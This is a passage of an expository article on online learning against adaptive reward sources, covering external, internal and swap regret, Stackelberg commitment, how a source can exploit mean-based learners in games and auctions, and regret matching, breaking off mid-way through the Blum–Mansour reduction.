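# Learning that resists manipulation when the source of feedback adapts to the learner

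## A learner and a feedback source that reacts to it

Online learning is the part of computer science that studies long series of decisions in which each decision brings a reward that nobody knows beforehand. "Online" means that the decisions come before all the data is in. Examples include a seller resetting a price every morning and a firm bidding in a daily advertising auction. The usual measure of performance is regret, the gap between what the decision-maker earned and what some simple alternative would have earned from the same rewards. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a survey of the field, dates algorithms that keep regret low back to the 1950s.

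In many applications, another party sets the decision-maker's rewards, watches its behavior and has something to gain. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of an online marketplace whose sellers use algorithms to set prices. The marketplace's owner can collect data on how those algorithms behave and write rules that take as much profit as possible, while the sellers may not even know how the owner makes its money. AI training can be similar. Developers update a model on scores from people or another model, and they may revise the scoring once they see what the model does. These settings raise the questions of whether the party setting the rewards does better by adapting to the algorithm than by behaving the same way throughout, and which algorithms remove that advantage.

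### The protocol

Two parties meet for n rounds, and n is the *horizon*. The *learner* repeatedly chooses one of k actions by an algorithm and updates on the rewards it receives. The *source* determines those rewards. (Papers variously call it the optimizer, adversary, leader or principal.) Round i goes like this:

1. The source fixes a reward uᵢ(a), between 0 and h, for every action a.
2. The learner, who has not seen these rewards, picks an action aᵢ, possibly at random.
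3. The learner receives uᵢ(aᵢ).
4. The learner observes some or all of the round's rewards.

Under *full feedback*, the learner sees the rewards of all k actions, including the ones it did not pick. For example, someone who puts a small sum into one stock each morning can see every stock's closing price by evening. Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the reward of the action it picked. A seller who charges 20 finds out how many people buy at 20, but not how many would have bought at 25.

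Sources also differ in whether they react to the learner. An *oblivious source* fixes its rewards in advance, so the learner's actions can't change them. A shop that prints its price list for the whole year is oblivious to any one customer, since its prices may vary from month to month but don't depend on what that customer buys. An *adaptive source* may let the rewards of round i depend on the learner's actions in earlier rounds. A delivery platform that personalises its terms is adaptive, since a courier who takes badly paid jobs in March may be offered more of them in April.

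A feedback source can adapt to the learner without being hostile. Slivkins (2019), in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, mentions a pricing algorithm that discounts a new product, after which buyers come to like it and will pay full price. An adaptive source's responses can also be fixed in advance. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, model the source as a set of rules, chosen before the first round, that covers every possible history of the learner's actions. An oblivious source is the special case in which the rule for each round depends only on the current action.

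### External regret

*External regret* compares the learner with the best single action, played in every round against the same rewards. Per round, it is

Regret = (1/n) · [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ].

The first sum is the total that one fixed action a would have collected, and the maximum selects the best such action with hindsight. The second sum is what the learner actually collected. Here are four rounds with two actions, A and B:

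| Round | Reward of A | Reward of B | Learner picks | Learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | | 1 |

Playing either action in every round would have earned 2. The learner earned 1, so its regret is 1 over the four rounds, or 0.25 per round. Playing A twice and then B twice would have earned 4, but external regret compares the learner only with the best single action, which an algorithm can match against arbitrary rewards, while no algorithm can match the best sequence. An algorithm has *vanishing* external regret (often called "no regret" in the literature) if its regret per round tends to zero as n grows, whatever the rewards.

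If the learner had played another action from the start, an adaptive source might have set different rewards, but external regret ignores this. Arora and colleagues describe its benchmark as a situation in which the source reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays different ones. Their alternative, policy regret, also counts how the source would have reacted to those different actions. External regret is still useful, and Slivkins points out that it is essential for results about repeated games and that proofs written for oblivious sources often extend to external regret against adaptive ones with very little extra work.

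### Why the learner has to randomise

The obvious algorithm, follow the leader, plays whichever action has the highest total reward so far. According to Hartline, this rule is optimal if the rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. On other sequences, it can fail completely. Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of A, and the rewards of (A, B) alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), starting with (0, 1). The learner picks A in round one and gets nothing. B now leads, so the learner picks B in round two, when only A gives a reward. The totals are then level, so the learner returns to A and the cycle repeats. It never earns anything, although always playing either action would earn a reward in half of the rounds.

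Every deterministic algorithm has this weakness. Because the algorithm involves no chance, the source can work out the learner's next action, set its reward to 0 and set every other reward to 1. The learner's total is then 0. With k actions and n rounds, the learner picks at least one action no more than n/k times, so always playing that action would have earned at least n − n/k. With two actions, the average regret per round is therefore at least one half, however long the game lasts. The source can do this without observing the learner's actions, since it can simulate the algorithm and write down the whole reward sequence before round one. Slivkins accordingly states the result for oblivious sources.

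Randomising helps because the source has to fix the rewards before the learner's draw. It may know that the learner will pick A with probability one half, but it cannot know which way the draw will fall. The best-known randomised algorithm is *exponential weights*, which also goes by the names Hedge and multiplicative weights. Write Uᵢ₋₁(a) for the total reward of action a over the first i − 1 rounds, and choose a learning rate ε > 0. In round i the learner gives each action the weight

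wᵢ(a) = (1 + ε)^(Uᵢ₋₁(a)/h)

and picks each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.

For the rewards in the table, with ε = 1 and h = 1, an action's weight doubles each time it is rewarded. The weights of A and B start at (1, 1) and become (2, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 2). The learner therefore picks the rewarded action with probability 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3 in the four rounds, with the drop to 1/5 occurring when the rewards switch to B. The expected reward is the sum of these probabilities, 1.7, as in Hartline's worked example. The best single action earns 2, so the expected regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

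Those four rounds also show the trade-off in ε. A large value made the learner quick to favour A and then left it poorly placed when B began to pay. A small value makes it steadier and slower to learn. For a known horizon, Hartline sets ε = √(ln k / n), and the expected external regret per round is then at most

2h·√(ln k / n).

With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.03. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, k, because it depends only on the logarithm of k. With a thousand actions instead of ten, it is about 0.05. No algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

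Drawing fresh randomness every round matters when the source is adaptive. Exponential weights already does this, but a close relative, perturbed follow the leader, can be run without it. Perturbed follow the leader adds a random head start to each action's total past payoff and plays the action with the highest sum. Against an oblivious source, drawing the head starts once, before the game, is enough. An adaptive source might infer them from the learner's past actions, so Hartline prefers a version that draws new ones every round, which keeps the same bound.

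The learner's regret bound is larger under bandit feedback because it must estimate the rewards it did not see. The standard method divides each observed reward by the probability with which the learner picked that action, and enters zero for all the others. If the learner picks an action with probability 1/10 and the action pays 1, the estimate is 10 when the action is picked and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. These estimates vary widely for actions the learner rarely picks, so it must spend some rounds on random exploration. Hartline credits Auer and colleagues with a bound of 2.63h·√(k ln k / n) per round. In the example with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.13, roughly four times the full-feedback bound.

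### The source's own payoff

So far, the source has had no goal of its own. In the proof about deterministic learners, it was simply malicious. A marketplace owner wants profit, which only sometimes costs the sellers money, and describing such a source requires a game. In each round, the source chooses an action x while the learner chooses an action b. One table lists the source's payoff for each pair (x, b), and another lists the learner's.

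The learner's table stays fixed for the whole game, so its reward for b can change between rounds only if the source changes x. Most of the theory relies on this assumption, which fails when a training process redefines the rewards. The learner need not know the source's table. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, assume that the learner knows its own table, but most common learning algorithms don't require this and can discover their payoffs as they play.

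Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a small game that shows what a source can gain by being predictable. The source picks Up or Down and the learner picks Left or Right. In each cell the source's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both choose once, at the same time. Up earns the source more than Down whatever the learner does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2). The learner can see this, so it expects Up and plays Left, and each side gets 1.

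Now suppose the source commits, meaning that it binds itself to a choice the learner sees before replying. If it commits to Down, the learner's best reply is Right, and the source gets 2. A non-binding announcement of Down would not work, because the learner would not believe it. Once the learner had settled on Right, the source would rather play Up and get 3.

The source can do even better by committing to a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing between Up and Down at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of Up. The learner then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right when p is below one half. While the learner plays Right, the source expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which grows with p. Once p passes one half, the learner switches to Left and the source's expected payoff drops to p. The source therefore does best by keeping p just below one half.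 At p = 0.49 it expects 2.49, and this payoff approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half.

That limit is the *Stackelberg value* of the game: the best payoff per round the source can get by committing to one strategy, possibly mixed, to which the learner best responds. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before a rival does. By convention, the learner breaks ties in the source's favour. This is generous to the source, because at p = 1/2 the learner is indifferent, and if it chose Left the source would get only 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost any payoffs the source might have, an optimal commitment that requires randomising leaves the learner with another best response that is worse for the source.

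In a repeated game, the source can avoid the tie by choosing odds slightly on the safe side of it, and it doesn't need a binding contract. If it plays the same odds every round, a learner with vanishing external regret will find the best reply from its own rewards. At p = 0.49, the learner loses 0.02 on average each time it plays Left, so the share of rounds in which it does so must fall towards zero. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved more generally, in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, that a source that knows the game can secure a payoff per round as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes against any learner with vanishing external regret. The result requires that the learner have no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

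### What "manipulable" means

The source can therefore get the Stackelberg value without any clever strategy. A learning algorithm is *manipulable* if, in at least one game, a source can get more than this value by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows. A one-off gain does not count, however large, because its average per round shrinks to zero.

Collina and colleagues define the term a little differently. They call an algorithm non-manipulable if the source gains nothing in the long run by adapting over time rather than committing to one fixed mixed strategy. The two definitions can differ for a learner that ignores feedback. A learner that always played Right in the game above would give the source 3 per round for always playing Up. That is more than the Stackelberg value of 2.5, yet the source would gain nothing by varying its play. The definitions agree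 for learners with vanishing external regret. Such a learner comes to best respond to any fixed strategy, so no fixed strategy can earn the source more than the Stackelberg value, and anything above it must come from changing play over time.

"Manipulable" is thus a technical term, and it differs from ordinary usage in two ways. A learner can do badly without being manipulated in this sense. When the source plays Up 49 per cent of the time, the learner's best reply earns 0.51 per round, about half of what the learner got when both sides moved at once, yet the source is only playing its Stackelberg strategy. Manipulation also need not hurt the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work on contracts in which both parties end up better off when the learner runs a manipulable algorithm.

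A non-manipulable algorithm does give the learner a simpler opponent, because the source has no reason to do more than repeat one strategy. Collina and colleagues value this most when the learner cannot work out what the source wants. Low external regret is sometimes enough to make an algorithm non-manipulable. Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner has only two actions, as in the game above, and its external regret vanishes, the source cannot get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. With three actions the source can sometimes get more, and the known remedy is to require low swap regret, which is a stricter condition.

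## How an adaptive source exploits a learner with low external regret

The standard algorithms for keeping external regret low all favour whichever action has paid best so far, so a source can predict them without knowing their details. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, gave this family a precise definition. With Uᵢ₋₁(a) again standing for the total reward of action a before round i, an algorithm is *mean-based* if, whenever

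Uᵢ₋₁(a) < Uᵢ₋₁(b) − γn

for some other action b, it picks a in round i with probability at most γ. The threshold γ has to shrink to zero as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, for example, the learner must give a probability of at most 0.05 to any action that trails another by more than 500.

Exponential weights fits the definition because when the totals of two actions differ by D, their weights differ by a factor of (1 + ε)^(D/h). With three actions, rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and the learning rate from the previous section, an action that trails another by 500 has about 1/180 of its weight, so the learner picks the trailing action less than 0.6 per cent of the time.

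Perturbed follow the leader departs from the current leader only when a random head start makes up the difference. In the version Hartline describes, the largest head start in the same example averages at most about 145. It grows only with the square root of the horizon, so as the horizon lengthens it becomes much smaller than a lag equal to a fixed share of the horizon.

EXP3 adapts exponential weights to bandit feedback by estimating rewards and sometimes exploring at random. Over many rounds, the estimated total rewards settle close to the true totals and the exploration rate falls towards zero, so Braverman and colleagues classify the common variants of EXP3 as mean-based.

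An algorithm can be mean-based without having low external regret. Follow the leader is mean-based because it never plays a trailing action, but its regret can be as high as one half per round. Conversely, some algorithms with vanishing external regret are not mean-based, including one that Braverman and colleagues designed to resist exploitation.

### A game with three actions

A source can sometimes beat its Stackelberg value when the learner has three actions. Deng and colleagues proved this with the game below, where each cell lists the source's payoff first. The learner's payoff for (Up, Left) is 0.1 here but can be any small positive number.

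| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The source gains only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Down prefers Mid, which makes the source lose 2.

The source can expect at most 0 even if it commits to a mixed strategy, so the Stackelberg value is 0. Let p be the probability that it plays Up. If p is below one half, the learner's best reply is Mid and the source gets −2. If p is between one half and 10/11, the best reply is Right and the source's expected payoff is 2 − 4p, which is never above 0. For higher p, the best reply is Left and the source gets 0.

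Suppose the source plays Up for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Down for the rest, against an idealised mean-based learner that always plays the action with the highest total, starting with Left.

| Rounds | Source | Learner | Totals of Left, Mid, Right at the end | Source earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

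The source averages 0.9 per round. The learner gains 50 in the first phase, loses 50 in the second and gets nothing in the third, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450. The learner's external regret is therefore 0, even though it played Right for 450 rounds in which Mid would have earned 1 each time. This error counts towards its swap regret.

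The source uses the first half of the game to set up its gains in the second. It loses nothing by playing Up while the learner plays Left, and this lowers Mid's total to −500. When the source switches to Down, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best reply, but its total takes 500 rounds to recover. The source has to stop after round 1,000, because Mid would then take the lead and the source would lose 2 in every further round of Down.

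Actual algorithms change actions more gradually than the idealised learner. Against exponential weights, with the learning rate used above adjusted for payoffs with a range of 2, the same half-and-half schedule earns the source about 0.26 per round in expectation over 1,000 rounds. The average is this low because Left's lead over Right never exceeds 50, so the learner still plays Right fairly often while the source plays Up. The average rises to about 0.80 over 100,000 rounds and approaches 0.9 as the horizon grows. Deng and colleagues let the small payoff shrink along with γ, which brings the source's average arbitrarily close to 1.

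This source is oblivious in the sense of the previous section, because it could fix its whole schedule before round one. It can plan ahead because it knows the learner's payoffs, the horizon and that the learner is mean-based. It doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm the learner runs. Watching the learner becomes useful when the source lacks some of this knowledge.

### Taking a buyer's whole surplus

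Braverman and colleagues earlier found the same weakness in a market. A seller offers one item per round to the same buyer, whose value for it changes at random each round. In their running example, there is a 50 per cent chance that the value is 1/4 and a 25 per cent chance each that it is 1/2 or 1, so the item is worth 1/2 on average. The buyer sees the value before bidding and runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each possible value. A seller who charges the same price every round can earn at most 1/4 per round, which is the Stackelberg value.

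A crude scheme already beats it. In each of 1,200 rounds the buyer can either stay out or bid 1 and receive the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the remaining 600. The three copies of the algorithm behave differently:

- At value 1 the buyer never loses by bidding and bids throughout.
- At value 1/2 bidding gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. Its total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer bids throughout.
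- At value 1/4 bidding gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4 per round. Its total reaches zero after 200 paid rounds, and the buyer stops at round 800.

From round 601 to round 800 the seller collects 1 every round. After that it collects 1 only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which happens in half of the rounds. The total is 400, or 1/3 per round.

The full scheme takes almost everything by staggering several such offers. Each option offers nothing at first, then gives the item away for a while, and then charges 1 until the end. With 1,000 rounds and settings that guarantee at least 80 per cent of the buyer's value in the long run, the first three of 17 options are:

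| Option | No item | Item free | Item costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1–100 | 101–1,000 |
| 2 | 1–133 | 134–220 | 221–1,000 |
| 3 | 1–249 | 250–324 | 325–1,000 |

In the copy for value 1/4, option 1 builds up a total of 25 while the item is free. Each paid round then lowers that total by 3/4, so it runs out after 33 paid rounds, at round 133. Option 2 becomes free at that point, and the buyer switches to it. Option 2's total runs out at round 249, just as option 3 becomes free. The buyer gets the item in every round but pays 1 in about a quarter of them, so its net gain is about zero.

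When the buyer's value is 1/2, option 1's total stays ahead for longer, so the buyer pays for 67 rounds before option 2 overtakes it and ends up paying in about half of all rounds. When the value is 1, the buyer pays in about nine-tenths of all rounds. Against an idealised learner, the seller earns at least 0.43 per round, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price and 0.5 if it took the buyer's entire value. The seller can get as close to 0.5 as it likes by lengthening the paid periods and adding more options.

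In general, option j offers nothing for the first (1 − (1 − δ)^(j−1))·n rounds, is free for the next (1 − δ)^(j−1)·(1 − ρ)·n rounds and costs 1 from then on. The table uses ρ = 0.9 and δ = (1 − ρ)/(1 − v), where v is the buyer's lowest value. Braverman and colleagues also give a version whose settings do not depend on the buyer's values, so the seller can fix every price in advance without knowing those values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that achieves the same full extraction from several mean-based buyers at once.

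The scheme depends on buyers who will bid more than the item is worth to them, since every option requires a bid of 1. In common formats such as first-price auctions, bidding above one's value is never worthwhile. Against a mean-based buyer who never does so, the seller's best policy is to charge the buyer's own bid and lower the minimum price over time. In the running example, one such schedule earns 7/24 per round, more than 1/4 but less than the crude scheme's 1/3.

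Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for an item worth 1/4 is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer cannot tell whether a run of high prices is a new norm or a passing anomaly. Still, a better algorithm exists. In the crude scheme, the copy for value 1/2 would have done better to imitate the copy for value 1/4, which stopped buying at round 800. Braverman and colleagues add such imitation to each copy's list of actions, so that the buyer also has no regret about behaving as if the item were worth less. Against this buyer, no seller can earn more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

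It is uncertain how closely real bidders resemble these learners. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with low external regret, but a bidder can have low regret without being mean-based.

### Steering the learner's totals

In both examples, the source manipulates the learner by influencing a few running totals, and Deng and colleagues generalized this approach. They treat the totals of the learner's k actions as the coordinates of a point. The space divides into k regions, one for each action, according to which total is highest. Each strategy of the source moves the point in a fixed direction, and the source's payoff depends on that strategy and on the region the point is in. The source therefore faces a *control problem*, in which it chooses a path through the space to get the highest average payoff.

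Only the differences between totals matter, so one coordinate can go. In the three-action game, let the first coordinate be Left's lead over Right and the second be Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Up moves the point by (0.1, −1) and each round of Down moves it by (−1, 1). The schedule from the table traces the path

(0, 0) → (50, −500) → (0, −450) → (−450, 0).

The source earns nothing on the first two legs, where Left leads, and 2 per round on the third, where Right leads. The path ends at the point where Mid would take the lead.

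Deng and colleagues proved that a source with a schedule fixed in advance can guarantee the best average payoff in this control problem, minus an arbitrarily small loss, against every mean-based learner, and that it can guarantee no more. They also simplified the search by showing that consecutive legs within one region can merge into a single leg in which the source mixes its strategies, with no change in its payoff. For example, the first 550 rounds above could become one leg in which the source plays Up with probability 10/11, or slightly more to keep Left in the lead. They conjectured that an optimal path needs at most k legs, either followed once from the origin or repeated as a cycle, but left open how to find one.

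Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) later showed, in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, that the most a source can earn against any learner with vanishing external regret can be found with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the three-action game, this maximum is 22/21, or about 1.05 per round. The source reaches it if it plays Up in 10/21 of the rounds and the learner answers every Up with Left and every Down with Right. The learner then averages 1/21, the same as it would get from always playing Mid, so its external regret is zero.

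Brown and colleagues designed a learner with low external regret specifically to play this way. They also identified games in which a source cannot reach the ceiling against any mean-based learner. Low external regret alone therefore permits more exploitation than the common algorithms do.

### The difficulty of computing the best manipulation

For larger games, a series of results suggests that no efficient method finds the best path. They all assume that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) considered a learner that best responds to the history in each round, as follow the leader does. They showed that no method can get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the source's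 best total in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision. But the shortfall in their proof is constant over the whole game, so it becomes negligible per round as the game gets longer, and a source might still come close enough for practical purposes.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, closed this gap for exponential weights by proving that any efficient method of playing against this learner must, in some games, fall short of the best achievable total by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The result holds even for very small learning rates, at which the learner's probabilities barely change from one round to the next.

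*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to every fixed mean-based rule that computes its probabilities from past rewards, provided that γ shrinks fast enough. The problem remains hard even if the source knows the rule exactly and can randomise in every round.

The proof encodes a problem known to be hard, *independent set*, as a game. The problem is to choose as many points of a network as possible without choosing two that are linked. In the game, each point has its own rewarding action for the learner. The source first "activates" a point, which takes some rounds and raises that action's total until it is the highest. It then "harvests" the point, earning 1 per round while the total falls back. If the source has activated two linked points, an alarm action has the highest total instead and the source earns nothing.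 A source that earned close to the maximum would therefore have found a large independent set, and finding even an approximately largest one is hard.

These theorems give learners limited protection. They concern near-optimal manipulation in specially constructed games whose size grows with the horizon, but a source may settle for any payoff above its Stackelberg value. In the three-action game, a simple two-phase schedule was enough to exceed that value. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make their games easy.

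The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, where the source's gain is the learner's loss. If the source plays the best reply to the learner's current probabilities each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's total regret. But in these games low external regret already prevents manipulation.

### What the source has to find out

So far the source has known the learner's payoffs, so it could find the Stackelberg strategy by solving a few small linear programs. If it doesn't know them, it has to try out mixed strategies and see how the learner replies.

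Brown and colleagues showed that if a search method needs Q observed best replies, running it against an arbitrary learner with vanishing external regret may take a number of rounds exponential in Q. It can take this long because the learner does not reply only to the source's latest strategy. A mean-based learner, for example, replies to totals from the whole history, so each new experiment may have to outweigh all the earlier ones. If the first experiment lasted 100 rounds and each later one lasted as long as everything before it, 20 experiments would take more than 50 million rounds.

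The number of rounds a source needs to study the learner is only polynomial in Q if the learner has low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of the game, as online gradient descent does. Brown and colleagues also constructed games in which a source can find its Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponential time against a mean-based one, even though a well-informed source can exploit the mean-based learner more.

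Outside information can shorten the search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a source that receives either a simulator that predicts the learner's next mixed strategy from the history of play, or an estimate of the learner's payoff table. The source uses this advice to compute a Stackelberg strategy. The error in the advice is how much less that strategy earns against the real learner's best reply than the true Stackelberg strategy would earn. An estimate can therefore get many payoffs wrong and still count as good advice, as long as the strategy it recommends earns nearly as much as the true one.

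With a sufficiently accurate simulator, the source can find a nearly optimal commitment in polynomially many interactions, counting those with the simulator. The result covers certain classes of learners and games in which the Stackelberg strategy is unique and every relevant best reply occurs for more than a tiny range of the source's strategies. It applies only to reaching the Stackelberg value, so a source that wants more still has to plan a path like the ones above.

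A cautious source with an estimated payoff table wants to come close to its Stackelberg value if the table is accurate and to keep its own regret low if the table is wrong. Handina and colleagues proved that, in general, no strategy guarantees both.

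## Internal regret and swap regret

In the three-action game, the learner played Right for 450 rounds in which Mid would have given a higher payoff, yet its external regret was zero. External regret did not reflect the mistake because always playing Mid would have gained 450 in those rounds but lost 450 in the rounds when the learner played Left. Internal regret and swap regret compare the learner's play with alternatives that can replace one of its actions and leave the others unchanged.

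### Definitions

For any two actions a and b, let G(a, b) be what the learner would have gained by playing b in every round in which it played a:

G(a, b) = Σ [uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a)], summed over the rounds i with aᵢ = a.

*Internal regret* is the largest of these gains. *Swap regret* picks the best replacement for each action separately and adds up the gains. Per round, they are

Internal regret = (1/n) · [ max over a and b of G(a, b) ]

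Swap regret = (1/n) · Σₐ [ max over b of G(a, b) ].

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, give the example of an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time they bought IBM. Internal regret allows one such replacement, while swap regret allows one for each stock the investor ever bought, all applied at once. Neither regret is ever negative, because an action may replace itself for a gain of zero.

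The two measures differ in the four-round example from the first section. A gave a reward of 1 in rounds 1 and 2, B gave a reward of 1 in rounds 3 and 4, and the learner picked A, B, A, A. In the three rounds when it picked A, A gave a total of 1 and B would have given 2, so G(A, B) = 1. In the one round when it picked B, A would have given 1 more, so G(B, A) = 1. The internal regret is 1 over the four rounds, or 0.25 per round, and the swap regret is 2, or 0.5 per round. The external regret was 0.25 per round.

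Swap regret is never smaller than internal or external regret, because its list of corrections may change only one action or send every action to the same replacement. It is also at most k times internal regret, because it is the sum of k gains and internal regret is the largest of them. For a fixed number of actions, swap regret therefore vanishes exactly when internal regret does.

The factor k matters when there are many actions. Suppose that one of 100 actions always gives a reward of 1, the rest give 0, and the learner picks uniformly at random. Replacing any one losing action with the winning one would improve only about 1 per cent of the rounds, so internal regret is about 0.01 per round. Swap regret is about 0.99 per round because it is measured against replacing all 99 losing actions. This is one reason Peng and Rubinstein (2023) work with swap regret in *Fast swap regret minimization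 and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*.

With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. Apart from leaving everything unchanged, the only possible rules are "always A", "always B" and "exchange A and B". Deng and colleagues point out that the gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so if neither of those gains much, the exchange cannot either. The source therefore needed a game with at least three actions.

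### The three-action game again

The next table groups the 1,000 rounds of that game by the action the learner played and lists what each action would have earned in those rounds.

| Learner played | Rounds | Left | Mid | Right | Gain from the best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 450 | −450 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

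No action in the bottom row beats the learner's actual total of 0, so the learner has no external regret. Swap regret uses the best action in each of the other rows. Replacing Right with Mid gains 450 and replacing Left gains nothing, so the swap regret is 0.45 per round. Internal regret is the same here because only one replacement helps.

The learner's own actions group the rounds. It played Right only after the source had switched to Down, so Mid would have earned 1 in every round in which it played Right. Hartline credits Camara and colleagues with the general idea that, by changing its action, a learner reveals that it had some information about when the rewards were changing, and that vanishing swap regret means it made full use of that information.

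Swap regret detects only patterns that show up when rounds are grouped by the learner's action. If the learner had played Right in all 1,000 rounds, there would have been one group of rounds, in which Mid and Right both total 0. Its swap regret would have been zero, even though switching to Mid at round 501 would have earned it 500.

Lower swap regret can also come with lower expected reward. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) describes a process in which every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that each action in turn has a tiny advantage for its own stretch of rounds. The policy with the highest expected reward always plays the action that currently has the advantage. But in every stretch, some other action will probably have done better by luck, and each of these missed gains adds to the policy's swap regret. A learner that sticks to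 one action has less swap regret and slightly less expected reward.

### From weather forecasts to games

These ideas grew out of work on forecasting. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other number. If it rained on half of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, the forecaster should have replaced every "30" with "50". According to Peng and Rubinstein, Foster and Vohra (1998) extended this kind of correction from forecasts to actions in general.

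Foster and Vohra applied calibration to games in 1997. Each player in their procedure makes calibrated forecasts of what the others will do and plays a best reply to those forecasts, according to the summary in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule that needs no forecasts. Blum and Mansour (2005; full version 2007) showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

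The terminology varies. Blum and Mansour credit Foster and Vohra with internal regret and present swap regret as their own, slightly stronger notion, while Peng and Rubinstein credit Foster and Vohra with swap regret. Hartline uses the two terms interchangeably.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, *regret matching*, starts from the action the learner played last. If that action was a, and t rounds have passed, the learner does the following:

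1. For every other action b, compute R(a, b), which is G(a, b)/t if this is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. Switch to b with probability R(a, b)/μ.
3. Otherwise, play a again.

The constant μ keeps the sum of the switching probabilities below 1, so the learner always has some chance of repeating its last action. Any μ above 2M(k − 1) is large enough, where M is the largest payoff in absolute terms. In the three-action game, M is 1 and k is 3, so μ = 5 works. Suppose the game has followed the table up to round 650, when the learner has played Right 100 times. Then R(Right, Mid) is 100/650, or about 0.15, and the learner switches to Mid in the next round with a probability of about 3 per cent. This probability rises as long as the source plays Down and the learner stays with Right.

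If every player follows this rule, all their internal regrets tend to zero. But the guarantee does not cover an adaptive source that follows a different rule. Hart and Mas-Colell note that opponents who know the learner's rule could keep the learner's regrets positive, and they offer a second version of the rule for that case.

In the second version, the learner's last action no longer matters. The learner instead chooses its probabilities p so that the switching rule would leave them unchanged. For every action a, the probability that would flow out of a must equal the probability that would flow in:

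p(a) · Σ_b R(a, b) = Σ_b p(b) · R(b, a).

Such a p is a *stationary distribution* of the switching rule. If the learner plays such a p in each round, every internal regret tends to zero whatever the other players do, and the expected regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

To see why, treat the positive gains G(a, b) as the coordinates of a vector. In the next round, G(a, b) changes by p(a)·[u(b) − u(a)] on average. Multiply each change by the current R(a, b) and add the products. The reward u(a) appears with a plus sign for what flows into a and a minus sign for what flows out, so it cancels. This happens for every action, whatever rewards the source chooses, so the average change is at right angles to the vector. A step at right angles adds only its own squared length to the vector's squared length. After n rounds the squared length is therefore at most proportional to n, the length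 to √n, and the regret per round to 1/√n. Hart and Mas-Colell derive the result from a general theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about steering averages of vectors.

### The Blum–Mansour reduction

Blum and Mansour also use a stationary distribution, but they build the learner out of existing algorithms. The learner runs k copies of an algorithm with low external regret, such as exponential weights, and assigns one copy to each action. The copy for action a has the task of finding the best replacement for a. Each round goes as follows:

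1. Each copy a outputs its own probabilities qₐ(b) for all k actions.
2. The learner finds probabilities p such that p(b) = Σₐ p(a)·qₐ(b) for every action b.
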